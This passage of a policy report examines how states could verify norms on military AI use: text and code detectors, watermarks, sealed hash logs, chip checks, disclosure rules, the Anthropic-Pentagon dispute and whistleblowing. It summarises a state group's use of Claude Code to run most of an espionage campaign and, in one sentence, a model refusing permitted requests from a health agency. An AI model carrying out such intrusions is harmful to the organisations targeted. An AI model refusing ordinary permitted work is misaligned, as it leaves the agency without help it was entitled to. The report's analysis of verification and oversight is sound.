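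*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose AI models on 36,427 documents. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini flagged one as AI-written and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the documents came from public collections.

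Mixed authorship is harder to judge. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an AI model rewrite 642 abstracts of published papers and tested two commercial detectors. Neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013–15, before such models existed. The detectors missed between 13.5% and 44.2% of the AI versions, depending on the detector and the age of the paper. When the model had only polished the author's abstract, they flagged 38–80% of the results. Those flags would be correct under a journal's ban on all AI use, but false accusations if the journal allowed polishing. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) likewise found that false positives depend on what a rule counts as AI text and remain a major problem.

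Norms on military AI mostly concern who made a decision, not who worded it. Desai and colleagues tested a similar distinction with stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of cases, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. A military targeting file would probably be harder to judge than a story because it contains a few formulaic lines instead of a plot and characters.

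Some models can also name the developer of the AI that wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right about 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no model got more than 35% right for the other eight developers. The models usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude, so an investigator who relied on them could blame the wrong company. Models can sometimes identify human authors as well. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews. This might help identify who wrote an unsigned order, but only if the writer had published a lot, because models almost never identified unfamiliar authors.

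Detectors are less reliable for code. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, tested three dedicated detectors and eight general-purpose models on programs by people and by seven code generators. Two of the dedicated detectors labelled almost everything as AI-written, including nearly all the human programs, which gave them an accuracy of 50%. With the simplest instructions, the best general-purpose model was right 76–96% of the time, depending on the generator. The test included only 18 human programs, so these figures are rough. Djire concludes that a detector can become obsolete when new code generators appear. This would be a serious problem for anyone examining software that an army had written with its own private model.

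False alarms also vary by programming language. In *From Tokens to Files* (2026), the worst language had about ten times the overall rate.

### How rare violations produce false accusations

Suppose an international body examines 10,000 documents, of which 200, or 2%, break a rule against AI use. Its detector catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other documents, so it flags 180 violations and 98 documents that followed the rule. Only about 65% of the 278 flagged documents broke the rule, although the detector classified nearly 99% of all documents correctly.

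| False positive rate | Real violations flagged | Innocent documents flagged | Share of flagged documents that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 180 | 1 | 99% |
| 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 10% | 180 | 980 | 16% |

The best text detectors now come close to the first row for English prose written entirely by AI. A code detector with an overall false positive rate of 1% could be in the last row for the programming language it handles worst. Flags are also less reliable when violations are rarer. If only 0.2% of the documents broke the rule, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would be correct on just 15% of those it flagged.

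A second detector helps if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two detectors on 1.77 million web pages from before 2022, when any flag was almost certainly an error. Both flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. In the example, requiring two such detectors to agree would reduce the number of innocent documents flagged from 98 to about one. Together they would still catch about 162 of the 200 violations, or more if they tended to catch the same texts.

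These calculations depend on error rates that researchers measured on texts of known origin. Nobody has a comparable set of airstrikes labelled by how the attackers chose each target.

### Weapons designs

A molecule is the same whether the idea for it came from a chemist, an old patent or a program. This matters because a program can propose dangerous molecules. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues had a company's drug-discovery software propose toxic molecules to explore how someone might misuse it. Within six hours it had listed about 40,000, including a known nerve agent, though the researchers did not make any of them.

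If someone made and used a poison designed with AI, investigators could analyse the substance without finding any sign of the software. Impurities in a sample can indicate how someone produced a chemical and sometimes link it to a stockpile, which helps identify the actor, but they don't show how anyone came up with the design. Tool marks on a machined part have the same limitation. Even an entirely new poison wouldn't be proof of AI use, because state laboratories were inventing nerve agents in secret long before AI could help them.

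Engineered DNA carries more information about its designer. A working genetic construct can be built in many ways, and laboratories tend to reuse favourite parts and methods, so their designs have recognisable patterns. In a public competition that Crook and colleagues described in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (2022), the best program picked the correct laboratory from more than 1,300 candidates about 80% of the time.

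All of those laboratories had shared earlier designs in a public collection. The method can't identify a laboratory whose work isn't in the collection, and a secret weapons programme would have no reason to contribute. It also wasn't designed to detect whether AI suggested a design. If a model proposed a sequence, the method might attribute it to the laboratory that built the sequence, to no laboratory, or to an innocent laboratory whose published work the model had imitated.

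If an AI model helped someone design such a weapon, the evidence is more likely to be in the model developer's records than in the weapon.

### What AI companies can see

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep account, payment and network details as well as the conversations. It can scan this material automatically for signs of abuse, and its investigators can link accounts that behave alike.

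Anthropic described what an AI provider's monitoring can reveal in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). In mid-September, it noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days, it traced the operation, closed accounts and warned the targets. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, broken into a few of them, and left 80–90% of the work to the model. The victims might have found the intrusions in their own systems, but only Anthropic's records could show how much of the work the AI had done.

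Outsiders had to take the company's word for this. Security researchers complained that the report contained no technical indicators they could check against their own data. A government that wanted to impose sanctions would need to see the underlying records.

OpenAI publishes similar reports, and it disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts between February 2024 and October 2025. Its February 2025 report described a tool for monitoring social media, whose makers claimed that it sent reports on protests in the West to Chinese security services. The tool appeared to run on an open-weight model from Meta, whose use OpenAI could not observe. OpenAI learned of the tool because its makers had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material.

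These reports can't show how much abuse the companies missed. The companies also have more reason to expose strangers with stolen credit cards than to expose a defence ministry that pays them millions.

### Sealed logs

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a record. Changing even one character of the record produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code. An army could compute a hash from the record of each targeting decision and give only the hash to an outside body. If a dispute arose, the army would produce the record of the disputed decision, and the outside body would compute the hash again. A match would show that nobody had altered the record since the army handed over the hash, and the other records would stay secret.

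Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed this for armed drones and other weapons that people operate remotely. Since new software could add an autonomous mode after an inspection, their scheme checks attacks afterwards:

- The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
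- A device called a "glass box", because its design is public, computes a hash of this record and adds the time of the order to attack.
- The station sends the result to a second glass box on the drone, which separately records when the weapon fired. The order must have come before the shot.
- Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the codes, while the state keeps the recordings.

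Altmann (2024) adds in *Verification Is Possible* that the organisation would request recordings months after an attack, when they no longer mattered to the fighting. It would choose attacks at random or because of something suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a person. A drone that destroys itself on impact, like the Kargu-2, would send its data to the control station before the attack. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, but says that the devices still need development and testing and that researchers must study how states might cheat.

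Random checks could be quite effective. Suppose a state carries out 1,000 drone attacks in a year, 20 of them without a human decision. If inspectors open 100 records at random, they have an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 20. If an opened record always reveals a violation, each violation has a 10% chance of exposure, just below the 11% detection threshold in the formal model's first numerical example.

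That assumption is generous, because a matching hash shows only that a record hasn't changed since the army sealed it, not that it was accurate and complete at the time. A video of an operator pressing a button doesn't prove that the operator exercised judgement, but it would show how long the operator looked at the target. Inspectors could then spot approvals as quick as the 20-second ones the Lavender officer described.

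The 2013 proposal covers remotely operated weapons, not software that recommends targets for other weapons. An army could seal a Maven recommendation and an officer's response in the same way, if its software recorded them. Gubrud and Altmann would not consider that sufficient, because they want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment. Maven's users could hardly meet that standard at 1,000 targets a day.

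The necessary cryptography is older than today's AI. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes software that creates tamper-evident receipts for individual decisions about what an AI system may do. Each receipt records the policy that applied and the evidence for the decision. The software does not include a public service or outside witnesses, which are the most important part in a dispute between states.

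### Chips and data centres

Other proposals would verify AI use through the computers that run it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into confirming that operators use AI chips as they declare and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. It describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates the feasibility of many individual methods. The last column of the table gives its rating for the closest match.

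| Layer | How it works | Readiness according to Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but severe security problems remain and some chips may need replacing | Medium, 1–4 years |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared use | Could be added to existing chips, but needs research and the strongest versions need new hardware | Medium, 2–5 years |
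| Sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, to check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Could be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain | High, 1–3 years |
| People (three layers) | Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence | Usable soonest, but of unclear effectiveness | High, under 1 year |

A "high" rating means no major technical hurdle remains. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year, though putting the method into use would take longer. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these estimates and call their assumptions very optimistic. In particular, they assume political will comparable to that behind the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without that will, even the methods rated "high" may take much longer.

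Satellites are a poor substitute for access because, according to Scher and Thiergart, they can detect large construction projects but probably can't distinguish an AI data centre from other data centres.

These methods are also a poor fit for most norms on military AI. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, such as training a leading model. An army with a trained model could probably vet targets with far fewer chips. Mass surveillance might come closer to that scale, because it means running a model over millions of people's messages. For weapons, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that tamper-resistant hardware could let states prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. Like the glass box, the hardware would work only on drones that a state had agreed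 to put it in.

### Three hard cases

Forensic methods are hardest to apply when someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware, when the AI runs on a classified network, or when the accused state holds the only logs.

| Method | Open-weight model on private hardware | Classified network | State that holds its own logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | Only if the developer built one into the model | Only if marked text gets out | Only if marked text gets out |
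| Text and code detectors | Can suggest that AI was used, but rarely which model | Only if text or code gets out | Only if text or code gets out |
| Provider monitoring | Nothing to monitor | Depends on who runs the servers and on the contract | Useful if the developer has its own records |
| Sealed logs | Only if the user agrees to keep them | Well suited, because the contents stay secret | Work if the state seals each record at the time |
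| Checks on chips and data centres | Usually too small to notice | Possible with devices that both sides trust | Can show whether the logs account for all the computing |

The developer of an open-weight model can't control how users generate text, so it has to train any watermark into the model before release. Users often train such models further, and *OpenStamp* (2026) found that this weakened the watermark with every method it tested. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), the most durable watermark was detectable in 70% of texts after 300 steps of further training but in only 37% after 1,500, at a false positive rate of 5%.

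The best evidence in such cases is usually the computer. Police with a warrant can seize it and look for the model's files and saved conversations, which makes a norm enforceable against a criminal group or a company, but no court can order a search of a foreign army's headquarters.

The text and records on a classified network usually stay there. If a document leaks, a detector could show that AI probably wrote it, but not whether anyone relied on it when choosing a target. Sealed logs suit classified work better than any other method here, because an outside body can hold the hashes without learning anything about the operations. Gubrud and Altmann note that someone who stole the whole collection of hashes would get only "strings of gibberish".

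Sealed logs can also restrain a state that holds its own records, but only if it started sealing them before the dispute. They can't help if the records don't exist, which US Central Command implied was the case when it said it couldn't link a particular strike to its AI-assisted operation.

A state could also refuse to produce a record. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation, much as nuclear inspectors treat a lack of cooperation as a warning sign. This would greatly help a norm on method, because every state can see whether a government handed over a record by the deadline.

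Some records will be lost in combat, so the treaty organisation would have to tolerate gaps without letting states use them to conceal violations. If 5% of all records were missing, inspectors who asked for the records of 40 suspicious attacks should expect about two to be missing, while fifteen missing records would need an explanation.

Altmann considers a lack of political will the main obstacle, and the recent record supports this. Nuclear-armed states that would not vote for a UN text urging them to publish their policies on AI and launch decisions are unlikely to let inspectors collect codes from their command centres.

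## What states and companies disclose about their use of AI

Most forensic methods need records that only an army or a company holds. Some governments report part of their AI use without waiting for an investigation, and AI companies set limits on what their customers may do. The table compares existing practices with one recent proposal.

| Practice | Who tells whom | What it omits | What happens if it is false |
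|---|---|---|---|
| Label on AI-generated intelligence | A US agency tells commanders and political leaders | Products that a person helped to make | No publicly known penalty |
| Inventory of government AI | US civilian agencies tell the public | Military and intelligence uses | Auditors may criticise it |
| Legal review of a new weapon | Military lawyers tell their own ministry | Usually everything, as far as the public is concerned | Outsiders have nothing to check |
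| US–Chinese statement on nuclear launch | Two presidents tell the world | How people keep control | Nothing, unless an insider speaks |
| Proposed notice to legislatures | A government tells a committee cleared to see secrets | Defensive systems and the underlying evidence | The committee can question the staff involved |
| Company usage policy | A customer makes a promise to its supplier | Whatever happens on the customer's own network | The supplier can end the contract, if it finds out |

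### Labels on intelligence products

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite images for the US government and runs Project Maven. It puts a standard label on reports that AI produced without human help. ExecutiveGov reports that the label applies to "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and that the NGA was the first US intelligence agency to use such a label routinely. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, described the practice in June 2025. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, he explains that commanders, the defence secretary and the president need to know what they are looking at.

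The label informs people inside the government, not the public. It also seems to cover only products that no person worked on. If an analyst spends a minute correcting a machine-written report, the label may no longer apply, even though the machine did nearly all the work.

Even so, the label shows that an agency can track where AI was used. US Central Command told Airwars that it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in a strike in February 2024, more than a year before Whitworth described the label. If planners now copied the label into the file of every target that relied on a labelled report, the command could answer such questions by searching its files. The Pentagon has professed this aim since 2020, when it adopted "traceability" as one of five principles for military AI, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025).

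### Inventories and weapons reviews

US civilian agencies must publish a list of their AI systems every year, and the lists for 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses. An inventory shows that an agency has a system, but not what the agency did with it on a given day. Guidance from the US Geological Survey separates these two kinds of disclosure. Its parent department lists AI systems, while the survey's scientists disclose AI use in each publication.

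The White House's instructions exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the public lists. A framework issued in October 2024 required national security agencies to list their high-impact uses too, but to send the lists to the president's national security adviser. In 2023 Congress's auditors found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 public lists they checked.

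Outsiders have few ways to learn what governments don't disclose about their military use of AI. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) points out that people can sue a company whose hiring software discriminates against them, but a government can often keep military evidence out of court by invoking state secrets. The Pentagon's strategy for adopting AI also has classified annexes.

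States also review new weapons before using them. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its members to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts reviews under its own policy. Article 36 does not require members to publish the results. No state has publicly disclosed such a review of an AI-driven cyber tool, according to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026).

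Published legal reviews of weapons would be useful, but a review can show only that lawyers set limits on a weapon, not that a commander later respected them. A software update can also make a review out of date, and a government could argue that a decision-support system isn't a weapon and so needs no review.

### The nuclear statement and the UN talks

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the commitment in a single sentence, which did not define control or provide for reports or inspections. Either government could still claim to be keeping the promise if an officer had only 30 seconds to confirm a program's advice to launch.

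The promise may well be true. Both governments already have strong reasons to keep people in charge, since a launch caused by a software error could destroy them. But the statement won't persuade a government that doubts the other side's word. It may matter more inside each country, where an officer who opposes automating a launch system can now cite the president's commitment.

For other military uses of AI, Mishra and colleagues found only overlapping, non-binding frameworks. It is still undecided whether the planned UN instrument on autonomous weapons will require states to keep records or report on their use of AI.

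A reporting duty based on the definition of autonomous weapons in the UN talks would not cover Maven. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose a broader test in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. The system must need machine learning to work and carry the risks that come with it, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain. It must also contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if only by advising a person. They count both Maven and Lavender as such systems. Their proposal concerns oversight in general, but the same test could determine what states must report. States that rely on such software would probably resist the test because they would have to report that software.

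### A proposal to notify legislatures

Malik and colleagues suggest that governments report to their own legislatures, which requires no treaty. Their scheme covers offensive cyber weapons that can start an operation without a person approving each attack and that could affect civilian infrastructure. It has four steps:

1. The government authorises the deployment, after recording which unit will run the system and which commander is responsible.
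2. Within 72 hours, it notifies a legislative committee that is cleared to see secrets. The notice confirms that officials reviewed who was responsible and weighed the expected civilian harm against the military gain. It also describes the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, but leaves out the classified evidence.
3. The committee questions the technical staff who carried out the review, in a closed session.
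4. The committee publishes its finding with the secrets removed.

If the government sends no notice, a separate legal duty to report comes into force.

The third step guards against false reports. One official can easily write a misleading summary, but several people will find it harder to keep up the same false story when a committee asks which records they read and how they weighed the harm. Malik and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this idea among committees that handle secrets. They also cite an argument from political science that legislators neglect routine inspections, which take effort, and prefer to wait for someone to complain. They hope a dated notice will give the committee a limited task that it will carry out.

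A bigger obstacle is that hardly any existing committee could lawfully receive the notice. Malik and colleagues examined the laws behind six of them.

| Committee | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Britain, intelligence and security | May consider an operation only if the prime minister agrees that it is not part of an ongoing one |
| Australia, intelligence and security | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, present or planned |
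| France, intelligence | The law excludes ongoing operations and the instructions behind them |
| Germany, intelligence | Oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India, defence | Has no legal right to classified briefings |
| United States, intelligence | Could receive notice of covert action, but not of most military cyber operations |

In several countries, the law that gives a committee access to secrets also bars it from examining current operations. Malik and colleagues think this compromise made access politically acceptable. The readings of the statutes are their own. Three separate runs of an AI model gave the same result, that only the US committees qualify. This is some evidence that the readings are consistent, but it does not replace review by a specialist in each country's law.

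US reporting requirements are also uneven. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 48 hours about a sensitive operation, such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person, but it can cover three months of offensive cyber operations in a single briefing. Congress could fix this by amending one law. For other countries, Malik and colleagues recommend starting from Canada's rules, under which a minister can block the review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends.

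They also note that their scheme would have a loophole if the duty to notify depended on the government finding a commander responsible, because the government could avoid the duty by never making that finding. The duty therefore has to begin with the authorisation.

The notice might reach the committee after the attack was over, so the committee would have a record but no veto. Other states would see only the redacted finding and would have to trust the committee. The scheme doesn't cover targeting software. A version that did could require one notice each time a government authorises a system for a campaign, which would be manageable even at 1,000 targets a day. The notice would not reveal what the software did in any single strike, but it would give legislators the names of people to question after a strike like the one at Minab.

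### What a developer can see

AI companies publish usage policies that list what customers may not use their models for. They can look for violations on their own servers, but they see almost nothing on classified networks.

The best evidence for this comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out undisputed facts. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a contractor and has no further role in deployment. It can't read what users type, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes a monitor that scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The court concluded that the usage policy for military work is "a purely contractual limit".

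Anthropic's monitoring therefore had practically no chance of detecting a violation. The company would have to hear about one from a contractor, a journalist or an insider, just as Microsoft acted against an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025 only after journalists had reported on the unit's activities. The Pentagon could make detection more likely without showing the company anything secret by letting its inspector general, who already investigates misconduct inside the department, review the risk scores.

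### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

US forces reportedly used Claude in a raid in Venezuela in January 2026, and Airwars attributes some of the tension that followed to that report. The Pentagon later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. The court order does not identify the operation or the executive's concern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

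The Pentagon and Anthropic were already negotiating. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

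Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a "supply chain risk", or might use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Sullivan notes that less than 24 hours later, US forces reportedly used Claude in the opening attacks on Iran.

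The formal designation followed on 3 March. One of the two laws Hegseth invoked defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never applied the label to an American company. Notice & Comment, a legal blog, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

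Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which disagreed:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, and struck down one designation along with the wider bans.
- In Washington, an appeals court dealt with the designation under the other law. It refused to suspend it in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, as told in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

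MeriTalk described the practical effect of the first split in April. Anthropic could not win Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. The August ruling did not change the Pentagon's position. A senior official insisted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* that the designation still applied. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Samuel Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court probably would. Unless the court reverses the September decision, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic.

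The Pentagon argues that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Officials also feared that the company might disable Claude during an operation or train a future version to behave differently. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that reserving control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. The appeals court's majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. One of those judges called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

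Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. It had also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The company said the government was punishing it for its views. In support of this claim, Lin noted that a day after the designation, a Pentagon official wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

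The evidence favours Anthropic on remote sabotage, because the government offered no evidence that the company could access a deployed model and later backed away from the claim. The Pentagon has a better argument about the model's behaviour. A developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and tests may not reveal every case in which it will refuse. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US public health agency, although Anthropic soon helped to resolve the problem. The risk of such refusals is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not explain why contractors should stop using Claude for non-military work.

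Neither side's contract terms would have let anyone outside the Pentagon see a violation. The Pentagon would have judged for itself whether a use was lawful under its own "all lawful uses" terms, or within the two limits under Anthropic's. But a Pentagon official testified that Anthropic also wanted the department to call for permission whenever it needed an exception, which might have revealed at least some of the most sensitive uses to the company. The Pentagon cited this proposal as evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations.

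### Who pays when a supplier enforces a limit

Anthropic suffered for defending a limit that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had violated. It did not accuse the Pentagon of breaking either rule. The company estimated in court that the full measures could cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers asked how the measures would affect them, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the US drug regulator. Lin's orders prevented some of the losses.

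Contractors paid too. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and might have to rebuild products that contained Claude.

The Pentagon could limit the disruption to itself by turning to other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon could choose from many suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". A limit that only one supplier insists on may do little to restrain an army that can buy a similar model elsewhere. If all the leading developers insisted on the same limit, the army would have to accept it, build its own model or use an open-weight one.

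The dispute may make such a united position less likely. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the September ruling exposes others to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The Pentagon's memo also listed the executive's question about an operation among its reasons for the designation, so even asking questions proved risky. Like the participants in the moral wiggle room experiment, a supplier that wants to keep its contracts now has a motive not to find out how the military uses its model.

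On the other hand, the dispute made the two limits widely known and showed that they had support. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The dispute also produced unusually good disclosure, because much of what the public knows about Anthropic's access to Claude on military networks comes from statements to a court, where lying is a crime.

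### When silence is informative

Voluntary disclosure attracts those with the least to hide. Mishra and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI follow a G7 code of conduct for AI developers, but both the code and the reporting on it are voluntary, so a careless developer can stay out. Those who disclose may also lose trust, as professionals did in experiments when they admitted using AI, while those who stay silent avoid scrutiny.

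A duty to report can make silence stronger evidence of a violation. Suppose that 100 military units use targeting software, and 40 of them break a rule that a person must properly check each target and do not publish their records. If reporting is voluntary and half of the 60 compliant units publish, 40 of the 70 silent units (57%) are violators. If reporting is compulsory and 57 of the compliant units publish, 40 of the 43 silent units (93%) are violators.

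This works only if violators can't safely publish false records. If half of the violators did, 77 units would publish records, and about a quarter of those units would be lying. Compliant units must also take the duty to publish seriously. In most scientific journals, so few authors declare AI use that a missing declaration reveals almost nothing about whether AI was used.

A duty to label AI-assisted work would also make part of a norm on method much easier for outsiders to judge if the documents ever came out. If every target file that drew on AI must carry a label, an unlabelled file amounts to a claim that people did the work alone. Someone who later obtained the logs would need to prove only that the software was used and the label was missing, not how far the software had influenced the officer.

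Labels lose this value if they appear on everything. Whitworth said the NGA wanted to use AI "for everything, not just targeting", and a commander who sees the same warning on every report will soon stop reading it. A more useful label would give the system's name, what it contributed, who checked the result, and how long they spent checking it.

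## Whistleblowers and leaks as a source of evidence

Outsiders can learn the AI's part in an act from a label or a log only if the army or company that holds it cooperates. Insiders can reveal the AI's part without permission, and most of what outsiders know about Lavender, and about Maven's role at Minab, came from them. Norms on method therefore depend partly on how often insiders speak and what consequences they face for it.

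### Societal verification

The physicist Joseph Rotblat wanted ordinary people to help police disarmament. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) reasoned that instruments able to catch 90–95% of violations are good enough for most weapons, but not for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, because a state that hid even a few bombs could blackmail the others.

Rotblat proposed a clause requiring every member state to make it a citizen's legal right and duty to report violations to an international body. Informing on one's own government would then no longer be treason. Scientists would also keep a register of specialists and note who changed jobs or stopped publishing. They would watch for institutes that hired more young engineers, or bought more equipment, than their stated work required.

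The idea dates from the 1950s, and its supporters disagreed about rewards. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested paying informants a million dollars. The accused government would provide the money and get it back if the information proved wrong. Rotblat thought payment might encourage false reports. He also feared that a government planning to cheat would flood the system with hoaxes to discredit it, so he suggested disregarding anonymous reports and perhaps punishing deliberate lies. According to Transcend's *Protecting Whistleblowers*, a model treaty banning nuclear weapons would give informants a right of asylum.

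Rotblat's evidence that people would come forward was a 1958 poll in six countries. At least half of the respondents in each country said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. Scientists and engineers were more willing than everyone else (84% compared with 69%). But respondents risked nothing by saying yes, and scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5% of the samples.

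Rotblat expected reporting to work better for nuclear weapons than for other weapons, because a bomb programme needs many specialists and people fear that nuclear war could end civilisation. Neither reason applies well to AI in targeting. A commander can cut the time for checking targets without building anything or hiring anyone, and the staff may see the change as ordinary work pressure. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) extended the idea to social media and commercial satellite images, which might help outsiders spot a new facility but not a cut in the time spent checking targets.

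Recent plans for verifying AI agreements mostly concern the development of large models, which still takes hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of the claims their employer makes to inspectors, so that employees could recognise false ones. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence employees. Unlike Rotblat, Baker and colleagues suggest allowing anonymous reports.

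Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, and cite strong precedents. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a state could give the forbidden work to a small, loyal team and keep it under surveillance. Automation would make such a team even smaller. They suggest requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that behaviour, but that person might also reveal the violation.

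### What the Google and Microsoft leaks achieved

In early 2018, Google employees learned that the company was supplying image-recognition technology to Project Maven. They argued about it on internal message boards, and the news site Gizmodo published the story on 6 March. By April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen later resigned. Managers had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but leaked emails later indicated that executives hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year.

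On 1 June, less than three months after the first report, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The leak worked quickly because Google needed its engineers more than it needed one contract, and the engineers could easily find other jobs.

The Pentagon moved the work to Palantir, which called the project "Tron" internally, according to Airwars. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

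The Microsoft case involved a clearer breach of a stated rule. On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian*, *+972* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The reports were based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. Some sources said the recordings had helped the army choose bombing targets in Gaza.

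Microsoft's terms forbid the use of its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, it announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people, but acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. After the August report, it hired a law firm to investigate again. Microsoft said this inquiry examined its own business records and did not read the customer's files. The records supported parts of the story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, seven weeks after publication, Microsoft disabled those services for the unit.

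The leak led to proof partly because the company learned from it which of its own records to check. A supplier that says it can't see what its customers do may still hold invoices, storage figures and emails that support or contradict an insider's account.

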